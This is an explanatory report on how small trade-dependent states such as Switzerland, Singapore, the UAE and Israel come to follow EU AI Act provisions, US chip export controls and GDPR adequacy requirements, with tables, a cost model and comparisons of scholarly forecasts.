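# How small trade-dependent states come to follow larger powers' AI rules

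## What counts as adopting another power's AI rules?

Small, trade-dependent states write few of the rules that govern their artificial intelligence (AI) companies. The European Union regulates AI products sold in its market, chiefly through the 2024 AI Act. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of the chips that leading AI models run on. Switzerland, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Israel all want large AI industries and have to take both powers' rules into account.

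In July 2026 BIS allowed the UAE government and a list of approved companies to receive advanced AI chips without a licence (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). In November it began to require licences for shipments of such chips to Singapore and four other countries, except to qualifying buyers with American headquarters, according to Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Neither the UAE nor Singapore had an AI act of its own, so a comparison of national AI statutes would show no change in either place, although companies in both had new American conditions to meet. Whether this counts as "adopting" American rules depends on the definition, and people use the word in several ways.

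### Small and trade-dependent

A small trade-dependent state has a home market too small to make foreign companies adapt to its rules. It also trades so much relative to the size of its economy that its own companies cannot fall back on selling only at home when they dislike a foreign rule. A rough threshold is a population of about ten million or less and trade worth more than a year's gross domestic product (GDP). This cut-off is arbitrary, and one of the four cases does not meet it.

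Trade here means exports plus imports of goods and services, as a share of GDP. The ratio can exceed 100 percent because exports count at their full value, including imported parts, while GDP counts only the value the country adds. In 2023, Singapore's exports were 180 percent of its GDP and its imports were 143 percent (World Bank, 2024). *Economy, investment and finance* (2026), from the United Nations trade body UNCTAD, puts the 2025 ratio at 335 percent for Singapore, compared with 39 percent for China and 25 percent for the United States.

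| | Population | Trade as share of GDP | Main markets for goods exports | Source of leading AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | about 9 million | 134% (2024) | EU 40.5%, United States 16.5%, China 9.5% (2024) | US designers |
| Singapore | 6.1 million (2025) | 322% (2024) | Hong Kong 11%, China 11%, Malaysia 10%, United States 10% (2025) | US designers; US licence needed since November 2026, with an exclusion for qualifying US-headquartered buyers |
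| UAE | 11.0 million (2024) | 213% (2025) | India, Iraq and Saudi Arabia, 7–8% each (2024) | US designers; no licence for the government and approved companies |
| Israel | about 10 million | 58% (2023) | EU and United States | US designers |

The trade shares are the latest values in the World Bank series reposted on four web pages: *Switzerland Trade to GDP Ratio*, *Singapore Trade to GDP Ratio*, *United Arab Emirates Highest Trade Openness* and *Israel Trade to GDP Ratio*. The values are not all from the same year, but all four series include 2023, and the countries rank in the same order that year.

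Israel does not fit the label "small trade-dependent state" well. Its trade is worth a little over half its GDP, a ratio closer to China's than to Switzerland's. It still belongs in the comparison because its home market is small and its AI companies depend on foreign customers and American chips, which the trade ratio does not capture.

Switzerland passes the threshold, partly because it trades so much gold. The World Trade Organization's data page *Switzerland* lists unwrought gold as 24 percent of the country's goods exports and 28 percent of its goods imports in 2024, about $106 billion in each direction. Gold passing through refineries is a poor measure of how far Swiss companies depend on foreign regulators. The EU's share of Swiss exports, which is two fifths, is a better one.

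Singapore has by far the highest ratio of the four, but the EU buys little of what it exports. In Trading Economics' *Singapore Exports Annual* (2026), the Netherlands, Germany, Belgium and France together account for about 4 percent of Singapore's goods exports. If EU rules spread abroad only because of market size, they should influence Singapore much less than Switzerland. But these figures cover goods, and AI companies mostly sell software and services, so the figures are only a loose guide to where AI companies' customers are.

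It is unclear whether the UAE counts as "small". UNCTAD's *General profile* lists a population of 11 million and a GDP of $538 billion in 2024, and the Federal Register notice puts the UAE's investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion. Few countries of its size have that much bargaining power. Its export shares in the table are also uncertain, because they come from Trading Economics' *United Arab Emirates Exports By Country*, which puts total exports for 2024 at $429 billion, while UNCTAD estimates $604 billion.

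None of the four is as small as the Cayman Islands. *When the framework doesn't fit* (Deasey-Weinstein, 2026) describes building AI policy there for 89,000 people, with a small civil service and no dedicated AI regulator. Switzerland and Singapore could each staff an AI regulator, so a lack of officials cannot be the main reason that neither has an AI act.

### Five kinds of adoption

Most of the vocabulary for this subject comes from the EU. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU through the pull of its market, without a treaty requiring it. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, objects that people now use the phrase for almost any route by which EU standards travel, and separates four of them: laws with reach outside the EU, imitation by foreign legislatures, voluntary adoption by companies, and EU standards that find their way into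 international agreements. The first three carry over to American rules without trouble. The chip controls add two routes that Greenleaf's list, made for EU law, leaves out, and international agreements raise a separate problem of proof. That gives five kinds of adoption:

1. A foreign law binds a company directly, which lawyers call extraterritorial application. A supplier normally needs an American licence to send advanced AI chips to a company in Singapore if that company's ultimate parent, the firm at the top of its ownership chain, has its headquarters in China, as BIS (2026) confirmed in guidance of 31 May.
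2. A company applies a foreign rule everywhere by choice, including where the rule does not bind it. This is de facto spread, and Greenleaf gives the American AI developer Anthropic as an example for EU rules.
3. A state copies a foreign rule into its own law. This is de jure spread, and Greenleaf points to Chile for the AI Act.
4. A state enforces a foreign rule on its own territory. UAE authorities work with an American export control officer posted in the country to stop smugglers from diverting sensitive American goods, the Federal Register notice says.
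5. A state or company accepts a foreign rule as a condition of a deal. Two UAE-based AI companies keep their approval for licence-free chips automatically only if they become American companies by 6 April 2027; otherwise they have to apply for it.

These differ in practice in who makes the decision and who can undo it. No one in Singapore voted on the licence requirement for Chinese-owned buyers or can repeal it. The requirement depends on who owns the buyer, so a company cannot avoid it by moving. A legal summary on Mondaq names Singapore, the UAE and Malaysia as places where the recipient's address makes no difference. A company that chooses to follow EU rules worldwide can later stop, perhaps only in the markets where compliance costs it most. When a parliament copies a foreign statute, local courts interpret it and local politicians can amend it, so over time it may come to differ greatly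 from the original.

Enforcing a foreign rule or accepting it through a deal ties a small state more closely to the rule's current version than copying it does. UAE officials who help enforce American export controls enforce whichever version is in force at the time. A deal can also change on short notice when the stronger party rewrites its side. In the July rule, BIS moved the UAE into a more favourable country group, the US classification that determines how a destination is treated. BIS did this without a treaty or a public comment period, and could presumably reverse the change in the same way.

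One transaction can involve several kinds of adoption at once. A shipment of chips to Abu Dhabi falls directly under American law, passes through a port where UAE officials watch for diversion, and may go to a company that has promised to become American. So it makes little sense to label a whole country an adopter or a non-adopter. It is more useful to look at how a particular rule reaches a particular company or ministry.

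Some deal terms are not rules about AI. BIS (2026) announced alongside the July rule that the UAE had also reaffirmed a commitment to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure. This commitment is part of what the UAE gives in exchange, but it does not govern how anyone in the UAE builds, sells or uses an AI system. Counting it as adoption would mean counting every trade concession as adoption too.

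The absence of a copied statute is also weak evidence that a state has rejected the model. Deasey-Weinstein argues that the AI Act presupposes regulators and assessment bodies that most countries lack. She writes that the EU set aside roughly €1 billion for implementation and enforcement, yet only 8 of its 27 members had designated their single points of contact. Her argument is strongest for very small jurisdictions, and she has a stake in it because she leads AI work on the Cayman government's digital strategy. Conversely, a country can pass a close copy of the AI Act but have nobody to apply it, so a copied statute doesn't show that the country regulates AI as the EU does in practice.

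### Convergence, arbitrage and niche

The five kinds describe how a single rule reaches a state. Other terms describe where the state ends up after years of receiving such rules, and each needs a test that could show it does not apply.

Convergence means that a state's rules, or its companies' practice, move closer to those of a larger power. Because this is a change over time, showing it requires comparisons at two dates, with a smaller gap at the second. The evidence is stronger if the small state moves again after the larger power does. For example, in May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council of the EU provisionally agreed to postpone the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. A country that had adopted the original dates and then changed them to match would be following the EU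 quite closely, while one that kept its own timetable might have borrowed the text once and made its own decisions since.

Regulatory arbitrage means attracting or moving business by exploiting the difference between strict and loose rules. Some business has to move because of that difference, so loose rules alone are not enough. The reason for a move is hard to show because companies also choose locations for tax, electricity, staff and proximity to customers. The best evidence is how companies respond when the difference changes. If a company arrives soon after its home regulator tightens a rule, and leaves when the host country tightens too, the rule probably mattered.

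The November chip rule concerns a suspected case of arbitrage. A Chinese company that cannot import advanced American chips may be able to rent time on them in a data centre in another country. According to BIS (2026), which released the rule but credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with drafting it, the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote computing in third countries to get around existing restrictions. If Chinese-owned customers now leave data centres in Singapore or Malaysia, that would suggest that the looser treatment of remote access had drawn them there. However, Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier arrangements of this kind. If those arrangements were always unlawful, the operators were breaking a rule rather than engaging in arbitrage.

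A niche is a specialised role, such as testing AI systems or translating between rule systems, that a state takes instead of copying larger powers or undercutting them. Governments like to announce niches. Singapore's national AI strategy refers to sustaining the country's position as a "trusted hub". Yang's *Transnational AI Ethics and Singapore’s Position in International Ethical Fragmentation* connects this with the country's wish to act as a bridge between East and West. Deasey-Weinstein argues that larger powers should treat small jurisdictions in general as testing grounds, because small jurisdictions can get every decision-maker into one room, try out a rule and revise it within months.

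An announcement shows only what a government wants. A niche exists when outsiders use it, for instance when foreign companies bring their systems to be tested or a foreign regulator accepts the results. Singapore has some evidence of this kind. In May 2025 it brought together more than a hundred experts from around the world to list priorities for AI safety research. But the experts limited themselves to technical research, so it is unclear whether governments would accept Singapore as a go-between on the rules themselves.

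The three outcomes can coexist in one country. A state might comply fully with American chip controls, keep lighter domestic rules than the EU, and run a testing service that both American and EU companies use.

### Similar rules from shared sources

Even a well-documented resemblance between two sets of rules doesn't show that one influenced the other, because both may draw on a common source. In AI policy, the most important common source is the OECD AI Principles, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development adopted in 2019 and revised in 2024. The OECD's members are mostly rich countries and include Switzerland and Israel. Its non-binding principles ask that AI systems respect human rights and fairness, that people can find out when and how these systems affect them, that the systems be robust and secure, and that someone be accountable for them. The European Commission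 proposed the AI Act two years after the first version. A Swiss or Israeli guideline that calls for transparency and accountability may therefore look European when its drafters were working from the OECD principles, which their own governments had helped to adopt.

The same themes appear in places where influence from Brussels is unlikely to explain them. China's science ministry issued ethical norms for AI in September 2021. Yang finds that their provisions on risk prevention, transparency, bias and misuse are much like those in international documents, but that the norms also contain a conception of national sovereignty that Western governments would not share. Common problems may explain part of the overlap. As Deasey-Weinstein points out, people in the Cayman Islands use the same platforms and automated decision systems as people in London or New York, and regulators who face the same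 complaints will often choose the same remedies.

Greenleaf treats the OECD Principles as a possible channel for European influence. If the EU gets its preferences into an international text, and other countries then legislate from that text, EU standards have spread indirectly. This is plausible, but it makes the claim of influence hard to refute, since nearly any resemblance can then count as evidence for it. Supporting the claim would require showing that a particular passage entered the international text at European urging.

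Shared details are better evidence than shared principles that one country's AI law was modelled on another's. Scholars who trace the descent of manuscripts look for shared errors, because two scribes can easily copy the same correct word from different originals but are unlikely to invent the same mistake. The AI Act has many similarly distinctive features, including a list of banned practices, a catalogue of high-risk uses, and fines set as percentages of worldwide turnover, none of which appear in the OECD Principles. A national law that reproduces the catalogue item by item very probably derives from the Act, either directly or through another law that copied it. If a law shares only a commitment to fairness and transparency with the Act, researchers can look in the drafting papers for a citation of the Act or for officials' explanations of why they chose its wording.

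## How can EU AI law bind companies outside the EU?

A software company in Zurich or Singapore that sells an AI system in the EU falls directly under the AI Act. If it sells the EU-compliant version everywhere else too, the Act shapes products in markets where it has no legal force. The wording of the Act determines which foreign companies it binds. Whether they also follow it outside the EU depends mostly on the cost of keeping separate versions, and scholars disagree about how far this wider influence will extend.

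### Which foreign companies the Act covers

Most duties under the Act fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses the system professionally. Article 2, which sets the Act's scope, covers any provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based and even if it charges nothing (current text reproduced in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

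Article 2 also covers providers and deployers outside the EU when someone uses their system's output there. Suppose a recruitment agency in Singapore ranks job applicants with AI software on its own servers and sends the ranking to an employer in Paris. The agency has sold no software in the EU, but the employer uses the ranking there, so the Act covers the agency as a deployer. Without this clause, companies could escape the Act by running their systems abroad and sending only the results to the EU.

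The clause's reach is uncertain. Data Protection Ireland's *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope part 2* (2024) points out that Article 2 differs from one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles. The recital refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU, while Article 2 requires only that the output "is used" there. Under the recital's wording, the Act covers the Singapore agency only if the agency intended its ranking for a European employer. Under Article 2's wording, the Act could cover the agency even if a client in Jakarta forwarded the ranking to Paris without telling it.

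Recitals help courts interpret a law but are not binding on their own, so a cautious company would plan for the broader reading. Bird & Bird's *European Union Artificial Intelligence Act guide* nevertheless describes the scope in the recital's terms. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 without settling the point. The comparison of the old and new wording in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* shows no change to this clause.

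The Act exempts systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, and systems that exist only for scientific research. It also exempts open-source systems, unless they are high-risk, involve a banned practice or fall under the transparency rules.

EU officials cannot easily inspect or fine a company that has no office or assets in the EU. Foreign providers of high-risk systems and general-purpose models therefore have to appoint an authorised representative, as Bird & Bird note. This is a person or company in the EU that accepts a written mandate to carry out the provider's duties under the AI Act. If the authorities cannot collect a fine, they can still order a system off the EU market, which is probably the more serious threat to a small exporter.

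### Duties and dates

The Act imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some are safety components of products the EU already regulates, such as medical devices and machinery. Others have sensitive uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The provider has to manage the system's risks, check the quality of its training data, write technical documentation, keep logs, tell users how the system works and make human oversight possible. The system also has to be accurate, robust and secure. The provider assesses whether the system meets these requirements before selling it, usually without an outside inspector, and monitors how it performs afterwards. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) counts 44 of the Act's 113 articles as specifically concerned with high-risk systems.

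General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules. Their providers must document the models, publish some of the information and adopt a copyright policy. If a model took more than 10^25 computing operations to train, the Act treats it as posing "systemic risk". Its provider must also test it, reduce any risks found and track serious incidents.

Few companies in small states train models of that size. Almada and Radu (2024) observe in *The Brussels Side-Effect* that most AI providers anywhere build on components or finished models from a handful of large suppliers. A start-up that turns such a model into a hiring tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though it may be unable to change the underlying model. The Act therefore requires the start-up and its supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the start-up needs to comply.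 If a Swiss start-up sells its tool in Germany, that contract can require an American model developer to provide this information and access.

An amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI became law in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in setting up technical standards, national authorities and assessment procedures, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The main dates are now as follows.

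| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans on certain AI practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties; fines for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including hiring |
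| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The explainer *Digital Omnibus on AI* objects to the common summary that the EU "delayed" the AI Act, because the amendment also added two bans and rolled back nothing already in force. This is right except that the amendment softened one duty. Since February 2025, companies had been required to ensure that their staff understood AI, and they now have to take measures to support that understanding.

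The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, when Article 101 took effect, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The maximum fine is 3 percent of annual turnover or €15 million. The Commission acts through its AI Office, which alone supervises these models. The amendment also put the AI Office in charge of most AI systems built on a general-purpose model developed by the same company or corporate group, and of AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. For these systems, the office can demand information, inspect premises, accept binding commitments and impose fines.

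A small foreign company that builds on someone else's model usually answers to national authorities in the EU rather than to the Commission, and the rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply. For now, the Commission's new powers mainly affect large developers, few of which are based in small states.

### Bradford's five conditions applied to AI

Bradford's theory, first set out in her article *The Brussels Effect* (2012), offers a reason why a company would follow EU rules when selling to customers in Dubai or Tel Aviv, which the Act's legal scope does not explain. In a 2021 interview in *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford names five conditions that must all hold: a large market, the capacity to regulate, strict standards, inelastic targets and non-divisible production.

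The EU has about 450 million consumers, and *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) estimates that it makes up at least 15 percent of the world AI market. The paper distinguishes the effect of a market's absolute size, which gives companies a reason to stay when rules tighten, from the effect of its share of a company's sales. If the EU accounts for a large share, the company has a reason to use the EU version of its product elsewhere too. This second effect should be stronger for Swiss companies than for Singaporean ones, if their software sales are spread across markets in the same way as their countries' goods exports.

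Regulatory capacity means having the expertise and institutions to write workable rules and enforce them. Almada and Radu thought the EU met this condition because it had consulted AI experts for years and could draw on decades of product-safety regulation. The 2026 postponement counts against that judgement, since companies cannot easily design products to meet unfinished EU technical standards.

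The Act is strict about only some AI systems. Siegmann and Anderljung estimate that high-risk systems make up 5 to 15 percent of the EU's AI market, and most other systems face light duties or none. They add that China regulated recommendation algorithms earlier and more strictly than the EU was likely to. A company that follows the AI Act may therefore still break another country's rules. For hiring software, the Act's high-risk duties become binding only in December 2027, so there are no binding duties to spread abroad before then.

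Bradford calls the targets of regulation "inelastic" when they cannot move away from a regulator. Investors can move money out of Europe, but European consumers stay where they are, so she expects consumer rules to spread more than financial ones. Because the AI Act covers systems whose output is used in the EU, providers can't easily avoid it by relocating servers. They have more discretion over how they classify their products. A provider can avoid the high-risk duties if it concludes that its system poses no significant risk, even though the system appears on the Annex III list. It must still document that assessment and register the system.

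The fifth condition, non-divisibility, is the most important in Bradford's theory. Production is non-divisible when a company cannot sensibly make one version for the EU and another for everyone else. The obstacle may be legal, as with a global merger, which companies cannot complete in some countries and abandon in others. It may be technical, when a service cannot separate its European users from the rest, or economic, when two production lines cost too much. AI products vary greatly in this respect. A social network's recommendation system learns from users in many countries at once, whereas a developer can adapt a hiring tool for each client.

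### One version or two

The choice depends on how the costs compare. For example, an imaginary Swiss company sells software for screening CVs (all figures are invented). It earns €2.0 million a year in the EU before paying €0.6 million to comply with the AI Act. Keeping a separate version for customers outside the EU would cost €0.3 million. Selling the EU version everywhere would lose €0.1 million on sales elsewhere, because some customers dislike the extra steps.

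The table shows the yearly gain from each choice, in millions of euros, compared with leaving the EU and selling the original version elsewhere.

| Choice | Loss elsewhere is €0.1m | Loss elsewhere is €0.5m |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the EU | 0 | 0 |
| Sell the EU version everywhere | 2.0 − 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.3 | 2.0 − 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.9 |
| Sell two versions | 2.0 − 0.6 − 0.3 = 1.1 | 2.0 − 0.6 − 0.3 = 1.1 |

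A second version costs the company €0.3 million, so it sells one version everywhere if doing so would lose it less than that. If the loss is €0.1 million, for example, customers in Dubai get software built to EU rules. If the loss is €0.5 million, the company keeps two versions, and the Act doesn't affect the one sold outside the EU.

For the general rule, let E be profit in the EU before compliance costs, C the cost of compliance, D the cost of a separate version and L the loss from using the EU version elsewhere.

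- The company stays in the EU if E is greater than C plus the smaller of D and L.
- If it stays, it sells one version when L is smaller than D, and two when L is larger.

The company pays C whether it makes one version of its product or two, so a high C does not by itself give it a reason to split the product. A high C can, however, drive a company out of the EU. If the imaginary company earned only €0.5 million there, it would leave, and the Act would not affect its sales elsewhere. This may be the more common outcome for companies in Singapore with few European customers.

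The rule simplifies a more detailed comparison by Siegmann and Anderljung. Their L includes revenue lost because customers outside the EU like the compliant product less, plus any compliance costs that rise with each extra sale, such as paying people to review the software's decisions. L can be negative if customers take EU compliance as a sign of quality. D is high when compliance requires "early forking", a change so early in development that the company has to maintain two technical systems from then on. D is low when the company can switch a feature on or off for each country.

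Real figures for compliance costs are hard to find. Siegmann and Anderljung report a Commission estimate that compliance would add 6 to 10 percent to the cost of developing a high-risk system, and a study for the Commission that put the figure as high as 17 percent. Both estimates concern the 2021 proposal. The Commission called its figure a theoretical maximum because it assumed that companies were not already doing anything the law would require.

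A company can also apply the rule to one duty at a time. Once its engineers have built a logging tool, using it everywhere costs little, but human review costs money on every sale. The company might therefore keep logs worldwide and offer human review only in the EU, so only the Act's logging duty would spread to other countries.

### Two forecasts from 2022

In August 2022, when the Act was still a proposal, Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively forecast that both companies and foreign governments would adopt parts of it. Two months earlier, Alex Engler, in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, had disputed some EU policymakers' claim that the law would set a worldwide standard. He expected strong effects in some products and on international platforms, but little effect elsewhere.

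| Type of AI | Siegmann and Anderljung | Brookings | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Companies likely to follow EU rules abroad | Clear effect, but foreign companies and governments help shape the standards | August 2028 |
| Hiring and worker management | Plausible | Strong on international platforms, weak for localised software | December 2027 |
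| Chatbots that have to identify themselves as AI | Likely for some | Likely on websites, less so in phone apps | August 2026 |
| General-purpose models | Likely for some | No forecast | August 2025 |
| Banned practices | Mostly unlikely | Mostly confined to the EU | February 2025 |

The forecasts agree more than their headlines suggest, and differ most clearly on software like that of the imaginary Swiss company. Siegmann and Anderljung thought a worldwide effect was plausible for hiring systems, depending on whether customers saw EU compliance as a benefit and how regional the industry was. Engler's Brookings analysis gave CV screening as an example where the effect would be weak. A developer already builds different models for different jobs, languages and regions, so keeping non-EU versions costs little extra and D in the decision rule is close to zero.

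Engler's contrasting example is LinkedIn, whose algorithms for placing job advertisements and finding candidates learn from one connected network of users. This makes a separate European version hard to build. Engler expected LinkedIn's owner, Microsoft, to resist laws elsewhere that conflicted with the AI Act. Voluntary compliance would then lead the company to lobby foreign legislatures.

Nobody can yet check the forecasts about hiring software, because the EU has postponed its rules on AI used in employment to December 2027, as the National Law Review confirms. A fair test would be to look for changes that companies make around that date for customers outside the EU and that no other law requires. The chatbot forecast can be tested now, since the EU did not postpone the transparency duties, apart from a limited exception, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains. But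 a notice on a chatbot in Singapore would be weak evidence of EU influence, because California has its own law on disclosing bots, which Siegmann and Anderljung mention as a rival explanation.

Checking the forecasts for general-purpose models poses a different problem. When a developer publishes information about a model to satisfy the EU, people everywhere can read it, so the rule has some worldwide effect even though the developer may not have changed the model. A safety test or safeguard that the developer introduced for the EU and kept for all users would be better evidence.

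Siegmann and Anderljung also predicted that countries smaller than the United States and China would be most likely to copy the Act if they needed compatible rules and had no large AI companies to oppose them. They thought heavy trade with the EU would add to the incentive. Of the four states compared here, Switzerland has the strongest trade reason to copy the Act, yet it has no AI act. This suggests that trade with the EU isn't enough, though one case doesn't refute a forecast about likelihood.

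### Product safety without the rights

Almada and Radu agree that parts of the Act will probably spread, but they see a danger in this. The EU can legislate only where its member states have given it the power, and protecting fundamental rights is not by itself a legal basis. The Act's drafters therefore relied on the EU's power to harmonise its internal market. They adapted the EU's existing method for regulating products such as toys and machinery, which requires manufacturers to show that a product meets technical requirements before they sell it.

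Product-safety law measures risk by multiplying the probability of harm by its severity. This works better for a machine that might crush someone's hand than for a hiring tool that slightly disadvantages some applicants in each of thousands of decisions, none of which does much damage by itself. Private standards bodies translate the Act's general requirements into technical specifications, and the public can seldom take part. Almada and Radu fear that companies and users abroad will treat compliance with those specifications as proof that a system respects people's rights, and neglect harms that the specifications leave out.

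One reply is that other countries do not share the EU's legal limits. As Almada and Radu acknowledge, they can copy the product rules and add stronger rights. *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* (Almada, 2025) cites a Brazilian bill that borrows the Act's framework and tries to strengthen its protection of rights. But governments with little technical expertise may find it easier to adopt the EU text unchanged.

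Besides product checks, the Act requires some deployers to assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights, and it lets authorities that protect those rights ask for information. These provisions answer part of the criticism for people in the EU. They help much less when the Act spreads through companies' choices, and there Almada and Radu's argument seems right. If the Swiss company sells its EU version in Singapore, the software arrives with its logs and documentation. But the employer there has no duty under the Act to assess the software's effect on applicants' rights, unless someone uses the output in the EU, and a rejected applicant cannot complain to an EU authority.

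Almada and Radu also object to how the EU negotiated a treaty on AI at the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, including Switzerland. They argue that the EU risked weakening a treaty that could have made up for the AI Act's shortcomings. The draft treaty started from general principles such as equality and human dignity. Israel took part in the talks as an observer. In 2022 EU governments authorised the Commission to negotiate, and draft instructions called for a text fully compatible with the AI Act. Almada and Radu do not count this as a Brussels effect, because it relied on diplomacy rather than the market.

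### One approach among several

Crum doubts that the EU is setting a standard for others to follow. He applies the theory of "experimentalist governance", which Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin developed to describe regulators who face a common problem without knowing the best solution. Each regulator tries its own rules, watches the others and copies what seems to work. Their laws may become more alike, but no single regulator leads, and the EU learns from other countries as well as teaching them.

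Crum bases this reading partly on the AI market. Users of a social network benefit from being on the same network as everyone else, so a few companies dominate. He argues that AI applications don't offer this benefit, and that customers can swap one model for another fairly easily. Providers can also adapt applications to each country, particularly when they build AI into cars or medical devices. If he is right, Bradford's condition of non-divisibility often fails.

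Crum also thinks the Act's unfinished design makes it hard for another country to copy whole. Apart from the bans and a few disclosure rules, the Act mostly prescribes procedures and leaves the technical details to later standards and codes of practice. High-risk systems are supervised mainly at national level and general-purpose models from Brussels, and Crum thinks one of these strategies may eventually prevail.

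Almada and Radu's account of how companies build AI suggests that, although applications may be easy to vary by country, the expensive models beneath them are not. A developer that has spent heavily on training one model has good reason not to train another for Europe. But it can often add or remove filters and notices by country, so the argument is strongest for duties that affect training. For physical products, Engler expects manufacturers to avoid running separate production lines, whereas Crum thinks that AI embedded in devices is easy to vary.

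The 2026 amendment gives some support to Crum, who expected the EU to keep revising its rules. But the EU officially attributed the postponement to late standards and a heavy compliance burden at home, not to lessons from other countries. The evidence for mutual learning would be stronger if EU lawmakers changed a rule and cited experience in Singapore or Japan as the reason.

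## Why has EU data protection law been copied more than the AI Act?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Many governments have imitated it, and Greenleaf counts such imitation by foreign legislatures among the most significant forms of EU influence. These governments had a practical reason. When the European Commission issues an adequacy decision, which finds that a country protects personal data well enough, companies can send data there from the EU without further safeguards. Crum notes that other countries have been keen to meet the GDPR's standards so that data can flow freely. The AI Act has no equivalent to the adequacy decision.

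### How a country gains and loses adequacy

Article 45 of the GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), requires the Commission to look well beyond privacy law when it decides whether a country protects data adequately. The Commission must examine the rule of law, human rights, the access of police and security agencies to personal data, and whether people whose data comes from the EU can enforce their rights in court. The country must have an independent authority that can enforce the rules. The Commission also considers the country's treaty commitments and its rules on sending data onward, since data could otherwise pass through an adequate country to places with weak protection.

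A country does not have to reproduce the GDPR for the European Commission to recognise its data protection standards. According to eucrim's *EU and Brazil Mutually Recognise Data Protection Standards*, the Commission found that Brazil's protection was "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. Brazil had passed a general data protection law in 2018 and later set up an independent authority.

According to the European Commission's *Adequacy decisions*, the Commission proposes a decision, the European Data Protection Board (which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators) gives an opinion, representatives of the member states approve the decision, and the Commission adopts it. For Brazil, this process ran from September 2025 to January 2026, ending more than seven years after the country passed its data protection law.

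The main gain from adequacy is less legal work. A payroll company in Zurich can process the records of a German employer's staff much as a company in Vienna would. A competitor in Singapore needs another legal basis for the transfer, usually a contract containing clauses the EU has approved. *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (Bhatti 2026), written for the Center for Data Innovation at the think tank ITIF, cites a study that linked adequacy to an increase in digital trade of up to 14 percent. Bhatti opposes the export of EU rules, so citing the figure is something of a concession, but it is a maximum rather than a typical result.

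A country can lose adequacy status in several ways. The Commission must review each decision at least every four years and monitor developments in between. If protection is no longer adequate, the Commission can amend, suspend or repeal the decision, immediately if the matter is urgent, and must then consult the country about a remedy. Transfers already made stay lawful. The EU's Court of Justice can also annul a decision, as it did in 2020 with Privacy Shield, an arrangement for sending data to the United States. The United Kingdom's decision will expire on 27 December 2031 unless the EU renews it, according to CADE's *Commission renews data adequacy decisions*.

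A change in the other country's institutions may alone put the status at risk. The privacy campaign group noyb argues in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* that a ruling against the independence of the Federal Trade Commission has major implications for the current US arrangement, which relies on that agency for enforcement. The group has an interest in the outcome, since its founder brought the case that ended Privacy Shield.

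### How Switzerland and Israel kept their status

Both countries already had adequacy decisions under the EU's 1995 data protection directive and were trying to keep them. The GDPR raised the standard the Commission would use to review those decisions.

Switzerland's first data protection act dated from 1992. The government proposed a complete revision in September 2017, parliament passed it in September 2020, and it came into force on 1 September 2023. The GDPR does not bind Switzerland, as the Swiss federal government notes in its history of the revision. But part of the reform was compulsory, because a separate EU directive on data in criminal matters binds Switzerland through its membership of the Schengen area. Parliament passed that part first.

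Switzerland revised its data protection law partly to keep data flowing freely with the EU, because losing that flow would make Swiss companies less competitive, according to the federal government's guide for small businesses, *New Federal Act on Data Protection (nFADP)*. The new act adds genetic and biometric data to the data classed as sensitive. Companies must now report security breaches promptly, build privacy into their products, make the most protective settings the default, and keep a register of how they process data, with exemptions from the register for smaller firms whose processing carries little risk. Firms that already complied with the GDPR had little to change.

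The Swiss act used to cover data about companies and associations as well as people, but the new version covers only people, as the GDPR does. A general wish for stronger privacy would not explain this reduction in protection, so it is better evidence of alignment with the EU than the new duties are. The Swiss did keep their own approach to penalties. Their act sets criminal fines of up to 250,000 francs, mainly for the individuals responsible, whereas the GDPR fines companies a percentage of turnover.

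The European Commission directly helped to shape Israel's rules. In a written answer to the European Parliament, it said that it had negotiated stronger safeguards and rights for data arriving from the EU (European Commission, 2025). Israel put these into law in May 2023 and later extended them to data processed domestically. Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026) notes that they include rights to have data erased and kept accurate. On 15 January 2024 the Commission confirmed the adequacy status of both Israel and Switzerland.

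Israel's parliament went further later in 2024 by passing Amendment 13 to the Privacy Protection Law, which took effect on 14 August 2025. Library of Congress' *Israel* (2025) describes the main changes:

- The Privacy Protection Authority's independence now rests on a statute. Previously it rested on government decisions.
- Public bodies, data brokers, banks, insurers, hospitals and others that process sensitive data on a large scale have to appoint a data protection officer.
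- Fewer databases need to be registered, but the controllers of sensitive databases covering more than 100,000 people must notify the authority.
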